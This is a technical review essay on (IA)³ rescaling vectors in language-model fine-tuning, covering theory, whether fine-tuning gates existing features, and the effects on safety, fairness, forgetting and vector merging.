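where I is the identity matrix. If γ starts at one and w at zero, γ² always equals 1 + ‖w‖². When w is a single number, the factor in front is therefore 1 + 2w², and by the time w reaches 1, the model corrects a given error three times as fast as it would without the scale. Wang and colleagues proved that, in this simplified model, the version with scales has a lower loss at every moment after the start.

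The improved design gives queries, keys and values separate scale vectors, adds scales after the weight matrices, and includes extra normalization. It lowered the final loss of the 0.12-billion-parameter model by 0.033. Widening the feed-forward layers to add the same number of parameters helped only slightly. As in the BatchNorm experiments, a few parameters helped far more as scales than as ordinary weights.

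*Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for why scales help. Training usually includes weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, while noise in the gradients tends to make them larger. These effects balance when the size of a weight matrix is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay. Quadrupling the learning rate would therefore roughly double the matrix's size, whether or not that suited the data. A multiplier on a whole row or column averages out much of the noise, so it can learn a size that suits the data.

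Velikanov and colleagues added such multipliers to a model with half a billion parameters and trained it on 200 billion tokens. The multipliers raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 30.8 to 32.0 percent with the Adam optimizer and from 31.9 to 33.0 percent with Muon, a newer optimizer. They can be merged into the weights after training. In the team's shorter runs, the advantage in loss kept growing while the learning rate was constant, which they take as evidence that multipliers lead to a better final model rather than only speeding up training. But the advantage shrank slightly once the learning rate fell, and faster learning alone can also widen the gap for a long time.

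On either explanation, the scales help because the weights are training too. When the weights are frozen, the equation for the effective weights loses its first term:

da/dt = wwᵀ(a* − a)

Training the scale with w frozen moves a only along the direction of w. Suppose w = (1, 0) and the best weights are (2, 1). A model that trains w can reach (2, 1) with or without a scale, and the scale affects only the path training takes. If w is frozen, training the scale takes the weights to (2, 0), and any further improvement has to come from rescaling in other channels or layers.

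## Do the results show that fine-tuning gates features and does not create them?

The results show that rescaling channels is enough to learn some tasks. It is tempting to conclude much more, along these lines:

1. (IA)³ can only change how strongly a network's existing channels contribute.
2. (IA)³ matches full fine-tuning.
3. Therefore, fine-tuning only needs to gate what pretraining has already built.

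This conclusion can mean three things. The weakest is that gating is enough for some tasks. A stronger reading is that the features those tasks need existed before fine-tuning. The strongest is that full fine-tuning itself works by gating, even though it is free to change every weight. Even if gating can solve a task, full fine-tuning could easily solve it in some other way.

Rescaling a layer's activations creates no new features within that layer, but it can change which inputs make a neuron in the next layer fire. (IA)³ performs well with a few dozen examples and a model like T0, but with thousands of examples it usually scores lower than LoRA. The results therefore support the claim that rescaling channels suffices for some tasks. They don't quite establish that gating existing features suffices even for those tasks, because the tuned model may depend on the changed responses of later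 neurons.

### Equal accuracy, different mechanisms

Suppose a neuron computes relu(z − 1) from a channel z in the layer below. Multiplying that channel by 2 changes the result to relu(2z − 1). Full fine-tuning could produce exactly the same function by doubling the neuron's incoming weight. Although the first change looks like gating and the second like adjusting a detector, no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish them.

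Real models can also reach similar accuracy in different ways. With four examples from a set of science questions, Mishra and colleagues got 87.7 percent accuracy by prompting and 88.3 percent by fine-tuning with LoRA, although the two methods generally produced quite different activations. This compares prompting with LoRA, so it doesn't show that (IA)³ and full fine-tuning differ in the same way.

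The strongest reading of the gating argument's conclusion depends on an extra assumption, that two fine-tuning methods find similar solutions when they start from the same weights and see the same examples. This is plausible when training barely moves the weights.

### Random networks

Frankle and colleagues trained only the scales and shifts in networks with random weights, and the networks became fairly accurate even though they had no pretrained features to turn up or down. A network's success after rescaling therefore can't prove that the features it uses existed before the rescaling.

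The best reply is that the random networks needed far more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, whereas Liu and colleagues trained (IA)³ on a few dozen examples per dataset. A random network trained on so few examples would probably memorize them and learn little else. Pretraining must have supplied something quite specific for the model to learn from so little data.

This is a strong reply, but pretraining could have supplied useful components instead of the finished feature. Suppose a network has one neuron that responds to "not" and another that responds to "good", but nothing that responds to "not good". A small change in the strength of the two signals might make a later neuron respond to the combination. The network would then learn from very few examples even though the feature was new.

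### Channels that serve several features

Even if fine-tuning only gates channels, it may not be gating features. For example, two features with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) share both channels. Multipliers l₁ and l₂ turn the first direction into (l₁, l₂), which stays on the same line only if l₁ = l₂, and then the other feature scales by the same factor. So no multipliers can strengthen one feature and leave the other unchanged, and training can favor one only by mixing the two.

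Much of (IA)³ acts on feed-forward neurons directly after a nonlinearity, where features somewhat tend to line up with single channels. Accuracy scores don't show how well they line up in a particular model, so that has to be measured separately.

### T0's earlier training

T-Few started from T0, a version of T5 that had already been fully fine-tuned on many prompted tasks. If that earlier fine-tuning created features for following prompts, T-Few only had to reuse them, so its success can't show that the earlier fine-tuning also worked by gating. When Zadouri and colleagues started from T5 without that preparation, a single set of (IA)³ vectors scored seven points below full fine-tuning, though its low learning rate may have contributed to the gap.

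T0's developers had held out from its training the kinds of task used to test T-Few, so whatever T-Few reused must have been fairly general. This supports the claim that the features existed before the few-shot training, but it doesn't show that the same is true of fine-tuning in general.

### Entity tracking and wrapped abilities

Researchers have also compared the internals of models before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential study, examined how Llama-7B tracks which objects are in which boxes. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and then asks for the contents of one. Llama-7B answered 66 percent of these prompts correctly. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one by updating all weights, both reached 82 percent.

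Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. A circuit is a set of components that can do the task without the others. Some heads in it detect the position of the right object, others pass this position on, and the rest fetch the object at that position. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, Llama-7B still scored 66 percent. With the same 72 heads kept, the two arithmetic-tuned models scored 73 and 72 percent, or 89 and 88 percent of their full accuracy.

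Those percentages overstate how much of the improvement the old circuit explains, because the starting point was already 66 percent. The circuit's 72 heads account for only six or seven of the 16 points that fine-tuning added, and the tuned models rely on other heads as well for the rest. A new search found circuits of 175 heads in these models. They included nearly all of the original 72, and the heads in each group had the same function as before.

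This pattern fits gating, since fine-tuning could have strengthened heads that could already do the same job. But the experiment would have missed some kinds of new feature, because the researchers left all the feed-forward layers in place. They also copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from the tuned models into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy to the tuned models' level. The copied outputs evidently worked with Llama's unchanged later layers, but they could have differed from Llama's own outputs in direction as well as strength, and gating would change only the strength.

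In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues controlled what small transformers learned in pretraining. They pretrained one model mostly to count how often the letter a appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b's in strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model learned to use this pattern as a shortcut, and removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count a's. The researchers call this kind of small addition on top of an old ability a wrapper.

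Wrappers are good evidence that old features can survive fine-tuning, but they aren't necessarily gates. For example, a model that counts the a's and adds one has to turn 3 into 4 and 7 into 8, which a learned shift could do but no single multiplier can.

The outcome also depended on the learning rate. In a transformer compiled from a hand-written program, fine-tuning at a low learning rate left the attention pattern on the old letter. A higher rate changed the pattern when the data offered no shortcut. So the finding that fine-tuning rarely alters old abilities partly reflects small learning rates and tasks that the old abilities could nearly solve.

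### Arithmetic the base model gets wrong

Llama-7B could already track objects fairly well before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose arithmetic tasks on which pretrained models did badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 500, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 9.9 percent to 63.6 percent, and the largest LoRA update raised it to 69.7 percent.

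The researchers estimated how much each connection between components influenced the output, kept the top 5 percent as the circuit, and tracked how it changed during training. The connections changed two to three times as much as the components. Some difference is expected, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganizes the connections into a new circuit, contrary to the earlier view that it keeps the old circuit and makes a few additions.

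Training with (IA)³ also produced new circuits, though with fewer changes than LoRA. Since (IA)³ freezes every weight, the method for identifying circuits can report a new circuit even when the original weights haven't changed. Suppose the cutoff for including a connection is an influence of 0.6, and one connection has an influence of 0.5. A multiplier of 1.5 could raise this to 0.75, and the connection would count as new although its weights had not changed. New circuits can therefore result from gating, and the similar changes under LoRA don't prove that LoRA created features.

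Full fine-tuning and LoRA also changed the circuit at similar rates during training. This is only weak evidence that different methods find similar solutions, because two models can change the same number of connections without changing the same ones.

### Old features, new uses

Later research on reasoning models found a feature that already existed in the base model but had a new effect after fine-tuning. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had fine-tuned on reasoning.

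They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and recorded activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Subtracting the average activation gave one direction per model, and the two directions were similar (cosine similarity 0.74). Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more often. Adding either direction to the base model's activations didn't make it backtrack.

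Turning this feature up by hand did not work in the base model, so fine-tuning must also have changed something later in the network. The result supports the claim that useful features exist before fine-tuning, but it counts against the simplest kind of gating, in which fine-tuning only turns the feature up. A multiplier later in the network might still explain the result by strengthening a response to the feature that was previously too weak to matter.

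The evidence comes from one pair of models, and the direction is only part of the mechanism. The direction was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Adding random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, though adding the direction had a much larger effect.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Whether a base model already has what it needs seems to depend on how it is later trained. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids from nine pairs of base and reasoning models. The base model writes the answer, but wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the hybrid adds one of 5 to 15 trained vectors to the base model's activations. Each vector is meant to induce one type of reasoning step, such as checking a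 result, and the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to use.

The clearest comparison involves two reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill learned by imitating another model's solutions.

| Reasoning model and test | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
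| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill, MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across all model sizes and three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent for models trained by imitation, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The average for the four models trained only by imitation is 8.5 percent.

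Information from the reasoning model about when to intervene can't alone explain the recovery, because both hybrids tested with random directions in place of the trained vectors did worse than their base models. However, about half of the gap on the two harder test sets remained for the larger models trained by reinforcement learning.

Venhoff and colleagues take the difference as evidence that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already perform, while imitation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for imitation could instead reflect shortcomings of their vectors. The hybrids also add vectors at selected tokens, which a fixed rescaling vector can't do. The experiments therefore test whether the base model can produce the right steps, but not whether multipliers alone could elicit them.

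### Features of a chat model

A more direct approach is to list the features of a base model and a tuned model and look for new ones. A crosscoder does this with a shared list of features, each with one direction in the base model and one in the tuned model. If the base direction shrinks to zero, fine-tuning seems to have created the feature.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the standard version of this method exaggerates the number of new features. It listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, but most of them also turned up in the base model. To check, the researchers calculated how much of each chat feature's direction best explained the activations in each model:

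ν = β_base / β_chat

Here β is the best-fitting multiplier. A ratio near one means the feature is equally present in both models, and a ratio near zero means it is specific to the chat model. We would expect a ratio of roughly 0.5 if fine-tuning had doubled the strength of an existing feature.

With an improved crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found features that appear specific to the chat model, including one that responds when a user states something false, one that responds to questions about the model's own experiences, and several related to refusing requests. To test their importance, the researchers added chat features to the base model's activations halfway through the network and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top candidates removed 50 percent of the difference in predictions over the first few tokens of an answer,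 compared with 6 percent for the other half.

This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning does more than gate existing features. But Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. About 40 percent of the chat-only features respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so some may be old features that now respond to those markers.

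Either possibility goes beyond gating at that layer, because gating leaves a feature's response to inputs unchanged. Rescaling in earlier layers could produce such changes, so the finding doesn't imply that (IA)³ would fail to reproduce them. The chat model's activations were also larger overall, and it amplified features that both models share, so fine-tuning may well have also done some gating.

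### Learning with thirteen parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. They trained only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and the model solved 91 percent of GSM8K's test problems.

It is unclear how much of that was learned, because the paper gives two accuracy figures for the untrained model: 76 percent in the text and 88.2 percent in the main table. The gain is therefore either 15 points or about three. Results on harder tests are more convincing. Over six sets of problems, average accuracy rose from 40.3 percent to 50.1 percent with 13 parameters and to 53.2 percent with 196, compared with 55.2 percent for full fine-tuning.

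It would be a mistake to count this as evidence for gating. The method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix by

W′ = W + UΣ(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the matrix's strongest singular directions and their strengths, the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices (two-by-two in the main experiments), and only the numbers vᵢ are trained. If the original layer writes c when it detects the direction a, and writes d when it detects b, an off-diagonal entry in Pᵢ makes it also write d when it detects a. One trained number can therefore connect two directions that the original matrix did not connect. A rescaling vector can't change the direction of any channel's incoming weights, even if it has half a million entries.

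Which parameters are trained may not matter much either. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap. In Frankle and colleagues' random networks, training randomly chosen weights worked far less well than training scales and shifts. The contrast suggests that good pretraining can make many kinds of small update effective, including ones that don't gate features.

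A small update limits how much new information training can add. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits, so nearly everything the tuned model uses must come from elsewhere, mainly pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already stored and that training changed only the style, for example by making the model write longer solutions. This fits the finding that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, which may have been pretrained on similar problems. But even if the information was already stored, the feature may be new, because a small change can combine old directions into a new one.

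### New facts and skills

A limit on information matters most for arbitrary facts. A random seven-digit number contains about 23 bits, so a 208-bit update can store at most eight of them. The standard (IA)³ vectors for Llama 3 8B contain 524,288 multipliers. At 16 bits each, they could store at most about 360,000 such numbers, and probably far fewer. LoRA and full fine-tuning can store more.

Morris and colleagues found that with 13 parameters, supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached 83 percent on GSM8K, eight points less than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do equally well.

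Their explanation is that the model has to absorb a different amount of information in each type of training. In reinforcement learning, a correct-or-incorrect grade provides at most one bit, so four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, repeated over three passes, give at most 90,000 bits. In supervised training, the model has to reproduce every token of a solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. The larger updates may therefore go partly to imitating style, which makes their size weaker evidence about new skills than it first appears.

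Skills that pretraining barely covered also seem to require more training. When counting b's made up only 0.1 percent of the counting tasks in pretraining, Jain and colleagues' model learned to count them properly only with the higher of two learning rates and data in which the shortcut sometimes failed. It learned more easily when pretraining had included more of this task. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics and code rose with LoRA's rank, which suggests the same, although a larger update might also help a model make better use of old features.

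*Bits That Count* proposes distinguishing between drawing out an existing ability and teaching a new one by estimating how much generalizable information a model gains during training. When the ability already exists, a few bits from a single example can sometimes be enough to reach much of the model's maximum performance. This measure could help sort tasks by how much information the model needs from fine-tuning, but it wouldn't show whether fine-tuning worked by gating features.

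### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Inspecting the learned multipliers would help answer this question. If a few neurons with recognizable functions had large changes and the rest stayed near one, gating would be a good description. Many small changes spread over unrelated neurons would suggest that the model was mixing features instead. In related methods, Frankle and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the learned scales were almost zero in a random network, while Liang and colleagues found that RED's scales hardly moved. Wang and colleagues came close to this experiment for (IA)³, but they tracked circuits instead of the multipliers.

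Rescaling a channel also changes the input to later layers, so neurons there may respond differently. Researchers could test whether the method depends on this by letting each multiplier change only its channel's direct contribution to the final output, while every later layer receives the input it would get without the multipliers. If accuracy held, the model would be gating in the strict sense, but if accuracy fell sharply, the method would depend on changing how later neurons respond.

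Testing whether full fine-tuning works by gating requires a different approach. For each channel, let w be its original weights and w′ its weights after full fine-tuning. The multiplier that best explains the change is

l = (w · w′) / (w · w)

For w = (1, 2) and w′ = (2, 3), this gives l = 1.6. Rescaling alone would produce (1.6, 3.2), leaving a remainder of (0.4, −0.2). Researchers could keep the multipliers, discard the remainders and measure how much of the improvement remains. They could also transplant trained (IA)³ vectors into the fully fine-tuned model to see whether the changes overlap, though the result would be harder to interpret. Prakash and colleagues did a related transplant, but they copied activations (head outputs) rather than scales.

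The most informative test would use a feature known to be absent from pretraining. Jain and colleagues ran part of this test with small models that write children's stories. They pretrained one model on stories without plot twists, then fine-tuned it to write twists. Other models had learned to write twists in pretraining, and the researchers had then trained them to stop. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the first model and the two others that started at the same level.

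| Training steps | No twists in pretraining | Relearning, first model | Relearning, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 31% | 56% | 44% |
| 300 | 44% | 69% | 81% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 75% | 81% |

Fine-tuning could evidently teach a model to write twists even when pretraining included no examples, but it took longer. The published percentages are rough, since nearly all of them match multiples of one sixteenth and may each come from as few as 16 stories. The classifier also labeled 12 percent of stories as having twists at the start, so the feature may not have been completely absent, or some of those labels may have been wrong.

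Jain and colleagues updated the weights in this experiment. Repeating it while training only rescaling vectors would test the gating argument much more directly. If rescaling failed where full fine-tuning succeeded, then its success on other tasks would be better evidence that the features for those tasks already existed. If rescaling succeeded with equally few examples, then even fast learning through rescaling would no longer be a reliable sign that a feature existed before fine-tuning.

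## Does rescaling disturb a model's safety training, and can the vectors be combined?

Fine-tuning can make a chat model more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. In tests on four chat models, (IA)³ left safety about the same or improved it slightly, perhaps because it hardly changed the models. But (IA)³ vectors trained on toxic comments made an older model much more toxic.

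### Safety and fairness in four chat models

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) used LoRA, (IA)³, prompt tuning and the closely related P-tuning to fine-tune instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They picked methods that people use on Hugging Face, although only 100 of the about 50,000 configurations they collected used (IA)³, compared with 48,007 that used LoRA.

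Each training run used about 20,800 examples from general chat datasets. Two of the six training settings used direct preference optimization. Repeating each run three times brought the total to 264 models. The researchers dropped 10 that failed to run properly and 19 that had become extremely bad at conversation, leaving 235.

To test safety, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in eleven categories and used Meta's LLaMA-Guard 2 model to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. Before fine-tuning, the share of safe answers was 93.9 percent for Llama, 92.1 for Gemma, 83.9 for Qwen and 55.2 for Mistral, which had no specific safety training. The fairness test had nearly 15,900 multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some were ambiguous, such as which of two pupils is bad at maths when the text only mentions that both stayed after class. The right answer to these was "unknown".

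Across all 235 models, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. (IA)³ improved safety slightly but significantly, and its results varied least. LoRA's improvement was not quite statistically significant, and both prompt-based methods made models less safe. (IA)³ also caused no significant overall change in fairness, while the other three methods lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions.

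(IA)³ and LoRA often made Mistral safer and left the other three models about as safe as before. (IA)³ made answers significantly safer on hate, malware, physical harm, economic harm and political campaigning. All four methods made answers less safe on child abuse content.

Taraghi and colleagues also varied the methods' own settings in one part of the experiment. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

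| Method | Safety | Accuracy, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³ on queries, values and feed-forward | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| (IA)³ on keys, values and feed-forward | +0.9 | −8.5 | −1.2 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | +4.9 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +7.1 | −6.0 | −8.1 |
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | −6.3 | −9.4 | −12.5 |
| P-tuning, 20 vectors | −15.3 | −21.6 | −9.6 |
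| P-tuning, 100 vectors | +2.6 | −22.3 | −18.1 |

The main experiments used the version in the first row, which scales queries. Liu and colleagues' original method scales keys, and that version did not preserve fairness, since accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by more than with LoRA. Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions, but their test could hardly have found one, because the smallest p-value it can give with four models is 0.125. The difference in accuracy on ambiguous questions had that p-value, because all four models did worse with scaled keys.

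The one-point gain in safety is also uncertain, because it is smaller than the difference between two judges' results for (IA)³. LLaMA-Guard classified 17.8 percent of its answers as unsafe, and GPT-4.1, used as a second judge, classified 21.1 percent as unsafe, though both ranked the methods in the same order.

### Gating, or just a smaller change?

(IA)³ may have preserved safety because it leaves each neuron's incoming weights unchanged, or because it changed the models less overall. The table favors the second explanation. The average change on every fairness measure rounds to 0.000, which suggests that the tuned models gave nearly the same answers as the originals. Four of the six settings used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is 1/150 of T-Few's.

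But a smaller change isn't always safer, since safety rose with LoRA's rank. The training answers may have taught the less safe models to refuse more often. Llama and Gemma were already so close to 100 percent on safety that at least half of the rank-16 gain must have come from Mistral and Qwen.

The study doesn't compare methods at equal task gains. GPT-4o rated each model's answers to 100 held-out prompts, but the researchers used these ratings only to remove the worst models. The prompt-based methods scored significantly lower than (IA)³ on these ratings too, so they may have damaged the models generally. The study also didn't include full fine-tuning for comparison.

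A fairer test could adjust the strength of each update after training. For (IA)³, this means replacing l with 1 + t(l − 1), where t = 0 gives the original model and t = 1 gives the tuned one. For LoRA, it means multiplying the update by t. If (IA)³ were still safer at strengths where both methods improved the model equally, gating would be a better explanation.

In principle, rescaling can weaken a model's refusals by turning down the channels they depend on. In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 large on toxic comments. The share of its sentences that were toxic rose from 5.8 percent to 20.5 percent with (IA)³, 34.3 percent with LoRA and 50.2 percent with full fine-tuning. (IA)³ may have raised toxicity the least because it learned the least from the data.

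### Forgetting

The same problem affects measurements of forgetting, the loss of abilities that the fine-tuning data don't cover. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B on either mathematics or medicine. They then tested the models on the trained subject and on general ability, which included following instructions, factual knowledge and reasoning. Each cell shows the change on the trained subject, then on general ability, in percentage points.

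| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, medicine | Llama, mathematics | Llama, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³ | 0 / −2 | −16 / +1 | +2 / −7 | −2 / −7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7 / −8 | +2 / −11 | −4 / −16 | −3 / −25 |
| Full fine-tuning | +15 / −13 | +7 / −13 | +6 / −13 | +3 / −27 |

(IA)³ caused the least forgetting of the three methods in every column, but it improved scores on the trained subject in only one. In that column, the model lost more than three points of general ability for each point gained, compared with about two under full fine-tuning. (IA)³ also made Qwen much worse at medicine without reducing its general ability, so low forgetting doesn't mean the vectors were harmless.

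Li, Lu and Liu (2026) point out in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* that PEFT-Arena used one learning rate for all methods and ran each configuration once. They tuned six other methods separately, with three runs each, and found that LoRA limited forgetting most consistently.

The choice of hyperparameters can matter more than the choice of fine-tuning method. In one experiment on Llama models, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) changed only the learning rate and batch size of supervised fine-tuning. This turned a 33-point loss of earlier abilities into a half-point gain and raised the gain on the new task from 9.3 to 12.1 points.

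LoRA is known for forgetting less than full fine-tuning, but this also depends partly on how much it learns. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the text model BERT was trained on several tasks in sequence. Forgetting was 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 percent with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still had the higher final average accuracy, at 64.5 percent compared with 59.5 percent.

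*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B when both had learned nearly the same amount. On MMLU, the model learned 168 new answers with each method, and lost 176 old ones with LoRA and 188 with full fine-tuning. On a set of medical questions, it forgot slightly more with LoRA. (IA)³ might likewise lose its advantage if it learned as much as LoRA, but none of these experiments tested that.

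### Taking the vectors off

Any forgetting caused by (IA)³ lasts only while the vectors are attached. Removing unmerged vectors, or setting every entry to one, restores the original model exactly because training never changed its weights. Removing unmerged LoRA also restores the original model, while reversing full fine-tuning requires a stored copy of the old weights. After merging, dividing each row by its multiplier recovers the old weights only approximately because of rounding, and a row multiplied by zero cannot be recovered this way.

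Vectors that can be removed exactly can still be unsafe to use. *When to Adapt* (Hou and Wang, 2026) describes (IA)³ and similar methods as always on, because they act on every input, whether or not it relates to the task. Since one batch can mix tasks, a system that knows which requests belong to the task can apply the vectors only to those. Hou and Wang's method instead acts mainly on inputs containing short word sequences from its training data.

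Their results also show that stable accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. An adapter trained on news articles changed 7.55 percent of a model's answers to medical questions, but accuracy fell only from 53.65 to 53.60 percent because the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

Removing the vectors in the middle of a conversation also doesn't undo all their effects. The model normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and it keeps using those it computed with the vectors until it recomputes them. The text it has already written stays in its input too. Removal also brings back the original model's faults, so without its vectors, Mistral would again give unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful requests. If one set of vectors was trained on two tasks together, removing it undoes the training for both.

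### Adding, averaging and multiplying

Separately trained vectors can be combined without further training. Since a multiplier of one changes nothing, a task's effect on a channel is the multiplier's deviation from one, δ = l − 1. Suppose tasks A and B have learned different vectors for the same three channels:

| Vector | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
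| Task B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Deviations added | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Scales multiplied | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Task A negated | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Averaging halves the sum of the two vectors' deviations from 1, so it weakens a change that is useful for only one task. In channel 3, one vector scales the activation up and the other scales it down, and their average is close to 1, which suits neither task. Adding the raw vectors without subtracting 1 would be a mistake, because two vectors of ones, which change nothing separately, would together double every channel.

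Multiplying the scales is equivalent to applying one vector after the other. It differs from adding deviations by a product term:

(1 + δ_A)(1 + δ_B) = 1 + δ_A + δ_B + δ_A δ_B

The last term hardly matters when the changes are small. With multipliers of 1.02 and 1.03, adding the changes gives 1.05 and multiplying gives 1.0506. But if both tasks multiply a channel by 0.3, multiplying gives 0.09, while adding the changes gives −0.4, which reverses the channel's sign. If task A switches a channel off and task B multiplies it by 1.5, multiplying keeps it off, while adding the changes gives 0.5.

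Negating a task's vector reverses its deviation from 1, so l becomes 2 − l. Applying both l = 1.5 and its negation, 0.5, scales the channel by 0.75 rather than restoring its original scale. Multiplying by the reciprocal, 1/1.5, would cancel the first multiplier exactly.

Averaging two vectors doesn't average the models' behavior either, because the scales in successive layers multiply. Suppose a signal passes through two channels in turn. Task A's vector doubles the first channel and task B's doubles the second, so either vector alone doubles the signal. The averaged vector multiplies it by 1.5 at each channel, or 2.25 in total.

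### Results with combined vectors

Zhang and colleagues first tested weighted averages on vectors for the same task. For each of eight language-understanding tasks, they trained (IA)³ vectors for RoBERTa base on two subsets of the data with different mixes of labels. The merged vectors scored higher than the two originals did on average on all eight tasks, by 4.0 points on RTE and by 1.3 to 2.3 points on the other five tasks measured by accuracy. On six of the eight, they did at least as well as vectors trained on both subsets together. The researchers tuned the averaging weights on validation data and reported validation scores, which may make merging look somewhat better than it was.

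Merging vectors for two tasks didn't help. With T5 base, the merged vectors scored 75.1 percent on RTE and 85.8 percent on MNLI, the same as the MNLI vectors alone. The best weighting probably gave the RTE vectors almost no influence. Merging LoRA updates raised the two-task average by 1.2 points over the better single update, and merging fully fine-tuned models raised it by 1.8.

Negation worked better. Negating the toxic (IA)³ vectors at 0.6 of their strength lowered GPT-2's share of toxic sentences from 5.8 to 0.9 percent, while perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 16.44 to 16.92. Negated LoRA did better on both measures, with 0.1 percent toxic sentences and a perplexity of 16.67.

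Zhang and colleagues also tried to move a sentiment classifier between product reviews and restaurant reviews by adding the difference between vectors trained on the two kinds of text. With (IA)³, this significantly improved accuracy in one of four cases, from 94.8 to 95.3 percent.

Later methods try to resolve conflicts like the one in channel 3. *TIES-Merging* (2023) first discards small changes, then chooses one sign for each parameter and averages only the changes that have that sign. In channel 3 the deviations are +0.4 for task A and −0.6 for task B, so the method chooses the negative sign and keeps only task B's change, which gives a merged multiplier of 0.4.

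*Closed-form merging of parameter-efficient modules for Federated Continual Learning* (2024) uses information about the inputs instead. For each layer, it looks for the merged vector whose outputs stay as close as possible to those of the separate vectors on their own tasks' inputs. If the vector scales the layer's output, the solution for channel j is a weighted average:

lⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ lᵢⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

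Here lᵢⱼ is task i's multiplier for channel j, and aᵢⱼ is the sum of the channel's squared outputs, before rescaling, on that task's inputs. Suppose channel 3 has a multiplier of 1.4 and a sum of 9 on task A, and a multiplier of 0.4 and a sum of 1 on task B. Its merged multiplier is (9 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.4)/10 = 1.3, which is close to task A's because the channel is much less active on task B.
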